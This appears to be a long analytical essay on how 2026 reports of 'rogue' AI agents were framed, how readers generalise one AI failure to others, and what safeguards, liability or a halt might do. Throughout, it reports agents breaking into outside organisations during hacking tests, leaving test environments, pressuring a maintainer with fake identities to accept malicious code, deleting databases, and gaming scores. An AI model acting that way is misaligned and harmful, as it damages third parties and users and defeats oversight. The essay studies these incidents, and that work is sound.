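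Krueger calls three incidents in three weeks a "pattern". They show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. If people ran only a million agent sessions a week, that would be one incident per million sessions. The incidents also do not all show the same fault. Yue had told her agent not to act without approval, and Krueger cites the agent's later admission that it broke this rule. The admission adds nothing, since Yue already knew what she had told it, and it does not show whether the model failed to follow the rule or the harness had dropped it from the prompt.

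Krueger's better argument is that these systems are "grown" by something like trial and error instead of programmed line by line, so developers can't install a rule that the model will never break. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe. On this view, a "rogue" agent is one that breaks its rules and is hard to stop, whether or not it has feelings or a secret plan.

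By that standard, the word fits OpenAI's agents, whose instructions ruled out any route except the intended flaw, but not the agent that deleted 48,000 files, which followed links it had mistaken for folders. Krueger himself sometimes goes beyond describing behaviour, as when he writes of AIs "turning against humans", which none of his three cases supports.

In August, Kamal Ahmed, Fortune's executive editorial director for Europe and the Middle East, argued in *‘Going rogue’* (2026) that the word "rogue" is convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility seems to shrink if the public believes that agents act on their own. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. Crawford used it to describe how the designer of a system, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the user can each blame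 somebody else.

Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic had told them to attack a fictional company, not a real one. One can deny that the agents had intentions without claiming that they followed orders.

The plainer word "faulty", which Ahmed's headline uses, also has a drawback, because it suggests a machine that has stopped working properly. Ahmed describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting the code, but that person refused. This behavior was harmful but fairly competent, which a reader picturing a broken machine would not expect.

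Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in an essay published by the university that OpenAI's agents worked under a scoring system that rewarded undesirable actions, and in a test environment with security holes. She writes that describing the agents in human terms shields these "serious technical blunders" from scrutiny and even wins OpenAI admiration. She accuses the company of encouraging this by reporting the events as though the models were the main actors.

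The titles of OpenAI's announcements only partly support that charge. The first mentions a "security incident during model evaluation" and a later one mentions "third-party impacts from misaligned models". Neither uses "rogue", which suggests that the journalists added the word. But the later title presents the models as the source of the harm and leaves out the people who ran them.

The press also reported the blunders. Newport's July essay cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one happened. Even *AI gone wild*, a consumer article from Tom's Guide, explains that safety limits were missing or incomplete. It compares the agent to a navigation app that sends a car through a playground because that is the fastest route. But it reassures readers too much when it claims that business and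 consumer tools need a person's explicit confirmation before they change files or run code, because many agent users have turned that confirmation off.

In *Fragments* (2026), the programmer Martin Fowler compares the break-ins to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In this comparison, the agents are dangerous but have no intentions, and the laboratory's controls are to blame. The comparison fits PocketOS less well, because the agent there was in ordinary use and nobody was trying to contain it.

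Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, prefer to compare AI to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The comparison fits well with their example of an agent that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They also apply it to PocketOS and Hugging Face, and write that the AI completed its task in all three cases. That is doubtful for PocketOS, because deleting the database did not finish the routine job, and for Hugging Face, because the agents broke the rules of the task.

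Calling an agent "rogue" does not always protect companies either. Krueger uses the word to argue that prosecutors should consider charging AI developers with endangerment. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Lieu describing the problem as a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". A company whose product can escape seems to need more regulation. The word excuses a company only if readers conclude that nobody could have kept the agent under control.

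### Whether companies profit from the confusion

Newport goes further than Ahmed or Dooms and accuses LLM companies of welcoming stories about rogue AI. "It's good business to keep us scared instead of angry," Newport wrote in August. People who are scared of a technology may look to its makers for protection instead of demanding compensation from them.

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Newport writes in *Study Hacks Blog* that Anthropic's stock-market launch became the largest in American history. Alarming abilities can also be good publicity, so a company that wants to be known for powerful hacking models may not mind headlines about its agent breaking into another company. Newport observes that the excitement over Anthropic's Mythos model gave the company a reputation in cybersecurity, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "increasingly aggressive training methods"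 to compete.

All this is evidence of an incentive, but Newport cites no internal message, former employee or marketing plan to show that a company chose the "rogue" story for profit. He calls a desire for publicity "the only real explanation" for running such agents on hacking tests, but companies also have an obvious safety reason to learn how well their models can hack before releasing them.

Amazon published two corrections within three weeks to keep AI from taking the blame, which is evidence against the idea that companies generally want AI to be blamed. Companies probably gain most from stories in which the failure took skill, such as an agent breaking through another company's defences, because these make the agent look powerful. They probably have no reason to welcome other stories, since an agent that deletes the system it was supposed to repair looks unreliable.

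Newport's own posts from September count against the idea that the fear is a sales technique, at least for some of the people involved. He quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, an engineer there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Newport was appalled that they were building something they believed to be so dangerous, but he did not accuse them of pretending. This doesn't refute the claim that companies benefit, because sincere people can still work for a company that profits from their warnings.

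Researchers could test whether the stories help sales by comparing customers' orders before and after coverage of a break-in, or by giving business buyers different versions of the same report and asking which product they would buy. The result might depend on the buyer. A government agency looking for a hacking tool could be impressed by a model that escaped its test environment, while a car rental company would probably want to know whether the model could delete its bookings.

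## Why people extend one failure to all AI

A headline about a single event can change what readers expect of other AI systems. Researchers have tested this by telling people about one system's failure and then asking them about a different system. People extended the failure to other AI systems more readily than they extended one person's failure to other people. This supports part of Newport's complaint, but none of the experiments involved an agent loop, and extending a failure is sometimes sensible.

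### One algorithm's mistake and another's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence, with 13 experiments and 3,724 participants. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

In one experiment, 205 people read an article based on a real news report. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas until a recalculation cut it to 32. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

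That gap is 0.36 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording made no difference. The tendency is real but modest, and it was almost the same size in a nationally representative American sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in computing (0.34).

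Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to see members of an outgroup, a group they do not belong to, as more alike than members of their own group. In a separate survey, participants rated how much various algorithms and people belonged to their own group. The average was 1.86 out of 7 for algorithms and 5.34 for people.

Another experiment, with 502 people, tested this explanation directly. Participants first read that between 35 and 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong, so they all started with the same error rate in mind. They still expected a second algorithm to make more mistakes than a second person, by 0.67 points. They also rated algorithms as more like one another than people are, and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points. Their scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference.

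The participants made a prediction before they rated how alike the algorithms were, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their prediction. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed what participants knew about the second system.

### What weakens the effect

Two pieces of information removed the gap.

| What participants read about the second system | Expected error, algorithm | Expected error, person |
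|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Different contractors train the states' algorithms, which have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| The algorithm makes the final decision | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| The algorithm assists a person, who makes the final decision | 4.30 | 4.60 |

The note about contractors came close to giving participants the answer, because it included a statement that the algorithms would be hard to group together. Still, participants used the information reasonably, so the effect looks more like a guess people make when they haven't been told how similar two systems are than a fixed prejudice against machines.

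The result for human oversight is harder to interpret. Participants may have trusted the algorithm more with a person in charge, or they may have been rating the person who now made the decision. Either way, such confidence would often be misplaced with coding agents, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed.

In another experiment, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had calculated benefits incorrectly. Those who read about the algorithm expected more mistakes from another algorithm (5.14) than those who read about the brand expected from another brand (4.21). But most of those who read about the brand assumed that people had made its decisions, so naming the company instead of the technology may have lowered expectations of further mistakes only because it hid the software's role.

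Every group in these experiments read about a failure, so the results compare algorithms with people but cannot show how much the news changed anyone's expectations. Participants might have expected more mistakes from algorithms before they read the news. The note about contractors is evidence against this as a full explanation, because a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite the note.

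The failures also affected what participants said they would do. In three experiments, those who had read about an algorithm were less willing to apply for a public service that used one, by 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 7. Expecting errors explained only about 25 to 30 percent of this reluctance. Much of the rest may come from a preference for dealing with a person, which is separate from generalising from a failure.

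### From one assistant to all AI

Most of these participants judged a second algorithm that did much the same job in another place. People can expect one benefits calculator to fail like another without thinking that all AI is dangerous. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) came closer to testing that broader belief, with two preregistered experiments.

Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a person, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and its group were to behave immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders.

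| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant. The difference between them fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that blame spreads equally among similar assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the sabotage made participants think worse of AIs in general but hardly changed their view of humanity.

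The effects are small to moderate. Manoli and colleagues report them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Sabotage explained 13 percent in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. The difference between how far blame spread for AIs and for humans explained less than 1 percent in the first and 4 percent in the second.

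Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. They also judged the human saboteur more harshly than the AI one (5.58 versus 5.17). In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong likewise found among 250 people that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether or not the error was serious. People can evidently be more forgiving of a particular AI than of a human and still draw conclusions about AI in general from what it did.

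The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The assistant had a name (Ezal), the groups were much broader, and everyone rated both AIs and humans. Any of these changes could explain why blame stopped spreading to other people.

### Sameness, unfamiliarity and inflexibility

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are, but they did not measure this. A simpler possibility they mention is that people have too little experience with AI to hold a stable opinion of it.

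A standard model of belief shows why this could be enough. Suppose that somebody's opinion of a group is equivalent to remembering n cases, of which k were bad. Their estimate of how often the group behaves badly is k/n, and one more bad case changes it to

(k + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose a person's opinion of AI rests on the equivalent of ten cases, two of them bad, and their opinion of humans on the equivalent of 1,000 cases, 300 of them bad. One new failure raises their estimated failure rate from 20 to 27 percent for AI, but only from 30 to 30.07 percent for humans. The person applies the same rule to both groups, without assuming that AIs are more alike. If this explains the effect, it should shrink as people gain experience with AI, whereas a sense that AIs are an outgroup could persist. The computing workers in Longoni's experiment generalised as much as everyone else, which is some evidence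 against the unfamiliarity explanation, although few of them can have had much experience of benefits software.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each of four experiments in different settings, people generalised an AI's error more widely than a comparable human error, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. This is partly correct for LLM agents. An employee who has deleted a live database will probably check the next command, but the network inside an agent does not change between runs unless its developers retrain it. Without retraining, somebody has to add a warning to the prompt or remove the agent's access to prevent a repeat.

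The kind of mistake may also matter. Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult, according to their paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* When an AI fails at something easy for a person, people conclude too much about its general ability. Deleting a folder of lecture notes while updating page numbers looks like that kind of failure. However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 577 people, found that people used an AI tool less when it made more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

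### Other studies, and self-driving cars

Later work with different systems and measures has found the same basic effect. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones, according to a summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every ten points higher participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it three or four points higher at the start of the next, so they carried over only part of what they had learned. Within a task, they changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, which is evidence against the idea that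 the public overreacts to every error.

An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found a form of the same habit. People expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

People do see differences between AI systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other things on qualities such as agency and moral responsibility, and their ratings differed from one AI to another. But participants had a list of systems to rate, while a news report about one agent gives readers no others to compare it with.

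Self-driving cars would make a good test because several companies build them and crashes get wide coverage. The research so far is suggestive at best. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (2023), 24 people rode in an automated car before trying an automated vehicle for pavements. Thirteen said their trust had carried over to the second vehicle and four said it had not. Two of the thirteen assumed that the same developers had made both, which would justify the carryover if true. The trust carried over after a good experience, so this result doesn't show whether distrust would carry over after a crash.

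*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research finding that news of an accident reduced trust in the technology, especially among people who had been enthusiastic about it. In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) warns businesses that one AI failure can reduce customers' trust in other AI systems, using the robotaxi company Cruise as an example. Neither source shows how much a crash by one company's car lowers trust in another's.

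The damage may not last, either. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put people in a driving simulator whose automation failed. Their trust dropped at once and then recovered completely. But they were judging the same system and could watch it work properly again, which a newspaper reader cannot do. The experiments on generalising measured opinions within minutes of the story, so they provide little evidence of what readers believe a month later.

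### What carries over to agent loops

A report about one agent probably lowers opinions of others, since this effect appeared in experiments with news stories, invented stories and several kinds of system. It is much less certain how far the effect extends. Only the second experiment by Manoli and colleagues included a question about AIs in general, and people may take that phrase to mean mainly chatbots and assistants. In that case, a lower rating would reflect a worse opinion of those systems, not of others such as route planners.

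The experiment also differed from most agent failures because the assistant harmed its colleagues on purpose, for selfish reasons. The deletion of the 48,000 files was a scope mistake. Readers might generalize less from a scope mistake than from sabotage when judging other AI systems, because a mistake gives them no evidence about motives. Or they might generalize more, because they expect every computer to make the same mistake. A report that describes an accident as an agent "going rogue" may make it seem more like sabotage than it was.

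Longoni and colleagues studied mistakes instead of sabotage, but the algorithms in their study only made calculations. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how students trust a general-purpose agent, notes that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When a system acts, people also have to judge whether it should have acted at all. The state had asked for the calculation of care hours that turned out wrong, whereas PocketOS had not asked for its database to be deleted.

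The other gap is that nobody told participants how the failed system was set up. They learned about contractors or a human decision-maker, but not what the system could access, which software ran its output or who was watching. Newport thinks people are missing these facts.

### When the inference is reasonable

A failure in one system is evidence about another to the extent that the second shares whatever caused the failure. Let s be the probability that it does, and suppose that sharing the cause always brings the fault with it. Let b be the probability that the second system has the fault for some other reason. The chance that the second system has the fault is then

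s + (1 − s)b.

If b is 2 percent and s is 0.8, as it might be for an agent with the same model and a similar harness, the chance is about 80 percent. For another company's coding agent, with s at 0.3, it is about 31 percent. AlphaFold shares nothing relevant with either, so s is zero and the chance stays at 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same news can justify alarm about one product and indifference to another.

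LLM products probably have a high s because so many of them depend on the same few models. Stanford HAI's *when ai systems systemically fail* describes the concern that systems relying on the same datasets and underlying models will repeatedly fail the same people. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, a blog post about a comparison of more than 350 models, reports that when models err, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers even more often. Models that choose the same wrong answers won't necessarily delete the same files, but their agreement is a reason not to treat a competitor's agent as an independent case.

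Agents that share a model can fail at different rates. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the same model overreached far more often in one harness than in another. Someone who knows only which model was involved in a failure therefore lacks much of the information they need. The deletion at PocketOS had several causes, and each is a warning to a different group of people.

| What contributed to the loss | Who has reason to worry | Who has little reason to worry |
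|---|---|---|
| The model's output requested a deletion nobody wanted | Users of other agents with that model and, to a lesser degree, of other LLM agents | Users of a protein predictor or route planner |
| The harness let the request through | Users of the same harness and settings, whichever model they choose | People who only chat with an LLM that has no tools |
| A key for web domains could also delete storage | Anyone with such a key, including people who run ordinary scripts | People whose agents cannot reach such a key |
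| The visible backups went with the database | Any company that keeps its only recent backups beside the original | Companies with a recent copy elsewhere |

By this test, the category "AI" is both too broad and too narrow. It includes hospital scan-reading software, which has none of these faults, and excludes a company that uses no AI but keeps its backups in the wrong place. "LLM" would also be too narrow for failures that come from gaming a score, since the boat-racing agent did this and was not an LLM.

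People can also generalise too little. An office manager who blames only Cursor for the PocketOS incident, and gives a rival's agent the same access, makes a worse mistake than one who becomes nervous about all AI. All eight Claude models that Anthropic compared did severe harm in some runs of its hacking exercise, so anyone who saw one do it would have been right to suspect the others.

People in the experiments roughly follow this rule. They assume that two algorithms have a lot in common, and when they learn otherwise, they largely stop extending one algorithm's failure to the other. If they are wrong, the error is in that assumption, which suggests that people who write about agents could correct it with a relevant fact.

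### How to test the wording

An experiment could test whether "unsupervised agent with file access" would supply that fact. Researchers could write one short report of a deleted company database and vary only how it describes the system responsible. One group would read that "AI" deleted the database, a second that "an AI agent" did, and a third that "an unsupervised AI agent with access to the company's files" did. A fourth group would read about the same company with no failure, to provide the baseline that Longoni's experiments lacked.

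Everyone would then rate how likely four other systems are to cause serious harm in the coming year: another company's coding agent, a chatbot without tools, software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, and a route planner. The story's effect on each system's rating is the average rating minus the baseline group's average. If the longer description leads people to generalize less broadly, the effect should shrink for the scan software and the route planner but stay the same or grow for the other coding agent. If all four effects shrink, the wording has only made the story less alarming.

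Rating four systems side by side might remind people that the systems differ, as rating both humans and AIs may have done in Manoli's second experiment, so the researchers should randomise the order and analyse each person's first rating separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each is for an outcome. The researchers could borrow this measure, because a good description might change whom people blame without changing how far the worry spreads.

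The experiment would have to be fairly large. The note about contractors lowered expectations of the second algorithm by about half a standard deviation, but it was a long sentence that spelled out the conclusion. A few words in a news report might do less than half as much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

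2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

people in each group, or nearly 1,600 for all four. Analysing only first ratings would take several times as many.

The longer description might fail because many readers don't know what an agent is. To test this, a fifth group could read the same description plus one sentence explaining that the program carries out a language model's commands without waiting for a person to check them. If only that group became better at telling agents from other AI, the explanation would matter more than the label. The researchers should also ask participants which settings they would choose for an agent on their own computer, because readers who worry less about scan software may still miss the more useful part of the warning and let an agent delete files without asking.

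## Whether the failures are inevitable

Someone who knows that an agent loop deleted the database may still think such a loss was bound to happen. Whether that is right depends on what "inevitable" means. It can refer to at least four different claims:

- Progress in AI must bring such failures.
- Any agent loop will sometimes fail.
- Given millions of runs, some loop somewhere will fail.
- Companies will go on running loops unsupervised.

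Newport calls agent loops a "type of system that will inevitably act erratically", but he denies that progress in AI makes such failures inevitable. He accuses OpenAI of presenting the July break-in as "the inevitable result of AI continuing to become more powerful", and replies that most AI systems that match or beat people are predictable and controllable. These positions are consistent, because AI could progress through other designs.

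### Progress and erratic behaviour

A better AlphaFold would still have no way to break into a server, so progress in AI as a whole need not bring such failures. The effect of progress in LLM agents is harder to predict, because newer models in Anthropic's tests were not consistently safer or more dangerous than older ones.

Several companies had similar incidents in the summer of 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) also lists Meta, whose model broke into another company's systems during a security test, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up answers. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the OpenAI and Anthropic test environments. That counts against calling the incidents at those two companies inevitable, although engineers often recognise a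 weakness only after an agent has used it.

Newport's claim about loops is well supported if "erratic" means that any loop will sometimes take an action nobody wanted, but too strong if "erratic" means that any loop will sometimes destroy something. When an LLM can only approve or reject a request, its worst output is a wrong decision.

Newport also predicts that agent loops "will not be the future of AI". If he is wrong, and the leading companies keep building mainly loops, failures will accompany progress in AI even though they aren't inherent to it.

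### Rare failures and millions of runs

Suppose that one run in 100,000 destroys something valuable, and that people start ten million runs a day. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of destructive runs is then

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 a day.

At least one disaster would almost certainly happen every day. Yet somebody who starts ten runs a day would have only a 3.6 percent chance of having one in a year. Newspapers could therefore report a new disaster every day even though most users never had one.

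The total number of failures also depends on how fast use grows. The number of people using OpenAI's agent products each week rose about sevenfold between June and September 2026. If each person started as many runs as before, the failure rate would have had to fall to about a seventh of its June level to keep the number of failures constant.

Real failure rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found the four known break-ins and no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. IT Brief UK reports what OpenAI found when it monitored its own coding agents for five months.

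| Runs examined | What counted | Number found | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| About 481 million Anthropic transcripts | Break-in at a real organisation | 4 | 120 million |
| 141,006 Anthropic security tests | Break-in at a real organisation | 3 | 47,000 |
| Tens of millions of OpenAI coding runs | Moderate alert from the monitor | About 1,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 43 UK institute tests of Mythos 5 | Unauthorised action affecting real people or organisations | 9 | 5 |

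The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest, largely because the agents had different opportunities. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no way to reach another organisation, since a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million for closer review. In the UK test, Mythos 5 had a hacking task, an open connection and none of the usual safeguards against dangerous hacking. BTW Media warns that dividing Anthropic's three incidents by the 141,006 runs would give "false precision", because the runs differed in model, set-up and opportunity.

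The counts may also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this tests the monitor only against cases somebody noticed. However, many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered the highest alert level.

These figures show that the failure rate of AI agents varies, and that the people who set up a run have a great deal of influence over it. None of the figures measures how often agents destroy ordinary users' files.

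### What lowers the rate or the damage

Narrow access limits what a bad action can affect. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told TechTarget that once an agent has access to data, tools and other systems, "the blast radius of a mistake can increase significantly". The UK institute no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. An agent may also ask for more access than it needs, so someone other than the agent has to set the limits. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude requested a role with full control of the account, and Anthropic says auto mode's check blocked the request.

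Backups that the agent cannot reach can let people restore within hours what would otherwise be lost permanently, though they don't prevent mistakes. Such backups saved Baude's lecture notes and PocketOS's database. They can't undo effects outside the files. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, which no backup could reverse. Anthropic says the cases in that report had minimal impact.

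The evidence for reviewing plans is weaker. Users reject plans far more often than individual requests, but nobody appears to have tested whether reviewing plans prevents destructive actions. It should help most when the overreach appears in the plan, but a plan to "rebuild the test folder" would have looked harmless to the developer who lost 48,000 files.

Choosing a better model can reduce mistakes and also affects how often attackers succeed with planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each on several models. With no automated check, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09 percent of the time against the latest Claude models and 19 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own check reduced the rate for its model to 5.8 percent. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against the Claude models succeeded, though the true rate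 could still be as high as about 0.4 percent.

The comparison between companies deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and published it while promoting auto mode, and OpenAI released a new version of its check before the results came out. But the gap between models is too large to ignore, and so is the improvement from adding a check to the same OpenAI model.

These measures work best together. If a check stopped 89 of the 100 hypothetical destructive runs a day, 11 would remain. If backups then fully restored nine out of ten losses, there would be about one permanent loss a day. A sevenfold increase in use would raise that to about eight. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they may not. For example, the script that deleted the 48,000 files also destroyed the Git history that should have restored them.

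### Loops that a machine can check

The best argument for unattended loops is that they can do valuable work nobody could supervise step by step. In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large group of agents to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

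According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex to collect and share the groups' best ideas. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

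People guided and monitored this work but could not have approved each step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take 7,500 hours, or 85 people reading nonstop for the whole 88 hours.

The result also counts against Newport's view that a long run will "almost certainly" garble its goal. These agents exchanged millions of messages and produced exactly what OpenAI had asked for. The researchers' guidance probably helped, but agents can keep to their original goal over a long run.

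OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. The translation and checking took 17 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check rather than trust the company about the mathematics.

A proof checker is a much better safeguard than a tired user. It applies the same rules to the last line as to the first, and it rejects a proof with a missing step, however confident the explanation. It also checks the proof before anyone relies on it, so if an agent spends two days on an argument that fails, only two days of computing are wasted.

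This reverses the effect of scale. If each attempt had only one chance in 1,000 of finding a valid proof, 10,000 independent attempts would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 percent.

The repeated attempts that make a rare success likely also make accidents nearly certain when agents work on live files. A mathematician can discard the failed attempts once one works, but a company can lose its database to a single failure, even after thousands of successes.

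An automatic check is not enough if it measures the wrong thing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had automatically scored tasks, but a flag was only evidence that an agent had exploited the intended flaw, and an agent could get one in other ways. A valid proof, by contrast, is what the mathematicians want. If an agent copied it from somebody else, that would raise a serious question of credit, but the theorem would still be true. Because the check covers only the finished proof, it would not reveal whether an agent had broken into a server while producing it, so OpenAI still needed monitoring and isolation.

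Checking has become much quicker, so it could be extended to other work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper into Lean. A commenter on the post put the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of the cost of the human work. On those rough figures, the process saves far more time than money. Cook suggests using the same methods to verify security policies and critical software.

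The main limit, which another commenter on Cook's post identified, is that a checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but not whether somebody "wrote down the right thing". Mathematicians had published an exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in advance, but a request to tidy a folder doesn't specify exactly which files the owner will need.

Engineers can still check parts of such a job. A rule against deleting a file unless an identical copy remains would have saved the student's exam notes. A rule against deleting anything outside the test folder, even through a link, would have saved the 48,000 files. But somebody has to think of each rule before the run, and neither rule would help the agent decide whether the student still wants last year's lecture recordings. Deleting files has no general equivalent of a proof checker because the right answer often depends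 on facts that only the owner knows. The agent can, however, move the files to a holding folder and let the owner decide later.

### Stopping the loops, or making someone pay

Newport wants LLM companies to stop running "such dangerous prompt loop experiments" and says the companies are at fault for any damage from further ones. He also wants regulators to constrain agent loops and enforce "stringent liability standards" for any illegal or damaging activity the loops cause.

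This sounds like strict liability, which makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the harm it does, even if they took reasonable care. Newport does not use that term, so he may mean only tougher penalties. The difference matters when nobody was obviously careless. Under strict liability, a car rental company that lost its bookings through PocketOS would not have to prove negligence, but the law would still have to specify whether PocketOS, Cursor, Railway or Anthropic should pay.

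Liability would give companies a reason to add backups and delays without a regulator having to choose the safeguards. It would also let them keep running loops that rarely hurt anybody. A complete stop would sacrifice much more, and if it covered every long run with a powerful model, it would have prevented the Navier–Stokes proof.

Newport's objection is strongest for hacking tests, where a mistake can harm an outsider who never agreed to take part. But companies run these tests partly to find out what a model can do before they sell it, as Anthropic argued in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Newport's alternative, having a person discuss hacking with the model, would not reveal what the model does when it works alone for three days. Somebody could put the model in a loop after its release, so its developer has a good reason to test this first, behind better barriers than OpenAI had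 in July.

### Halting development

Krueger proposes a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments would enforce by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips it needs. He does not foresee researchers finding a way to show that these systems are safe, however much companies invest. The shutdown would have to be global because stopping in one country would not stop the others. As a first step, he asks Anthropic to commit to stopping if its rivals do.

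The proposal addresses a much larger danger than lost files. Krueger fears AI that surpasses people and escapes their control, and a single such failure could be irreversible for everybody. Backups and liability payments work only if someone is still able to restore the files or collect the money.

A halt, however, is both too broad and incomplete as a remedy for the failures described so far. It would stop research on models that might overreach less, while existing agents could continue to delete databases unless governments also restricted their use. Although tests cannot prove that a model is safe, Anthropic's comparisons show that some models do much less harm than others under the same conditions. The main disagreement between Krueger and the companies is whether such improvement can keep up with models' increasing ability.

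### Checking the loops automatically

Automated review is meant to block harmful actions before they take effect, on the assumption that loops will sometimes request them. In Anthropic's own study, auto mode's check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The company says the check has also prevented serious accidents in its staff's work. In one case, Claude tried to shut down processes and delete computing jobs on a scale that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors.

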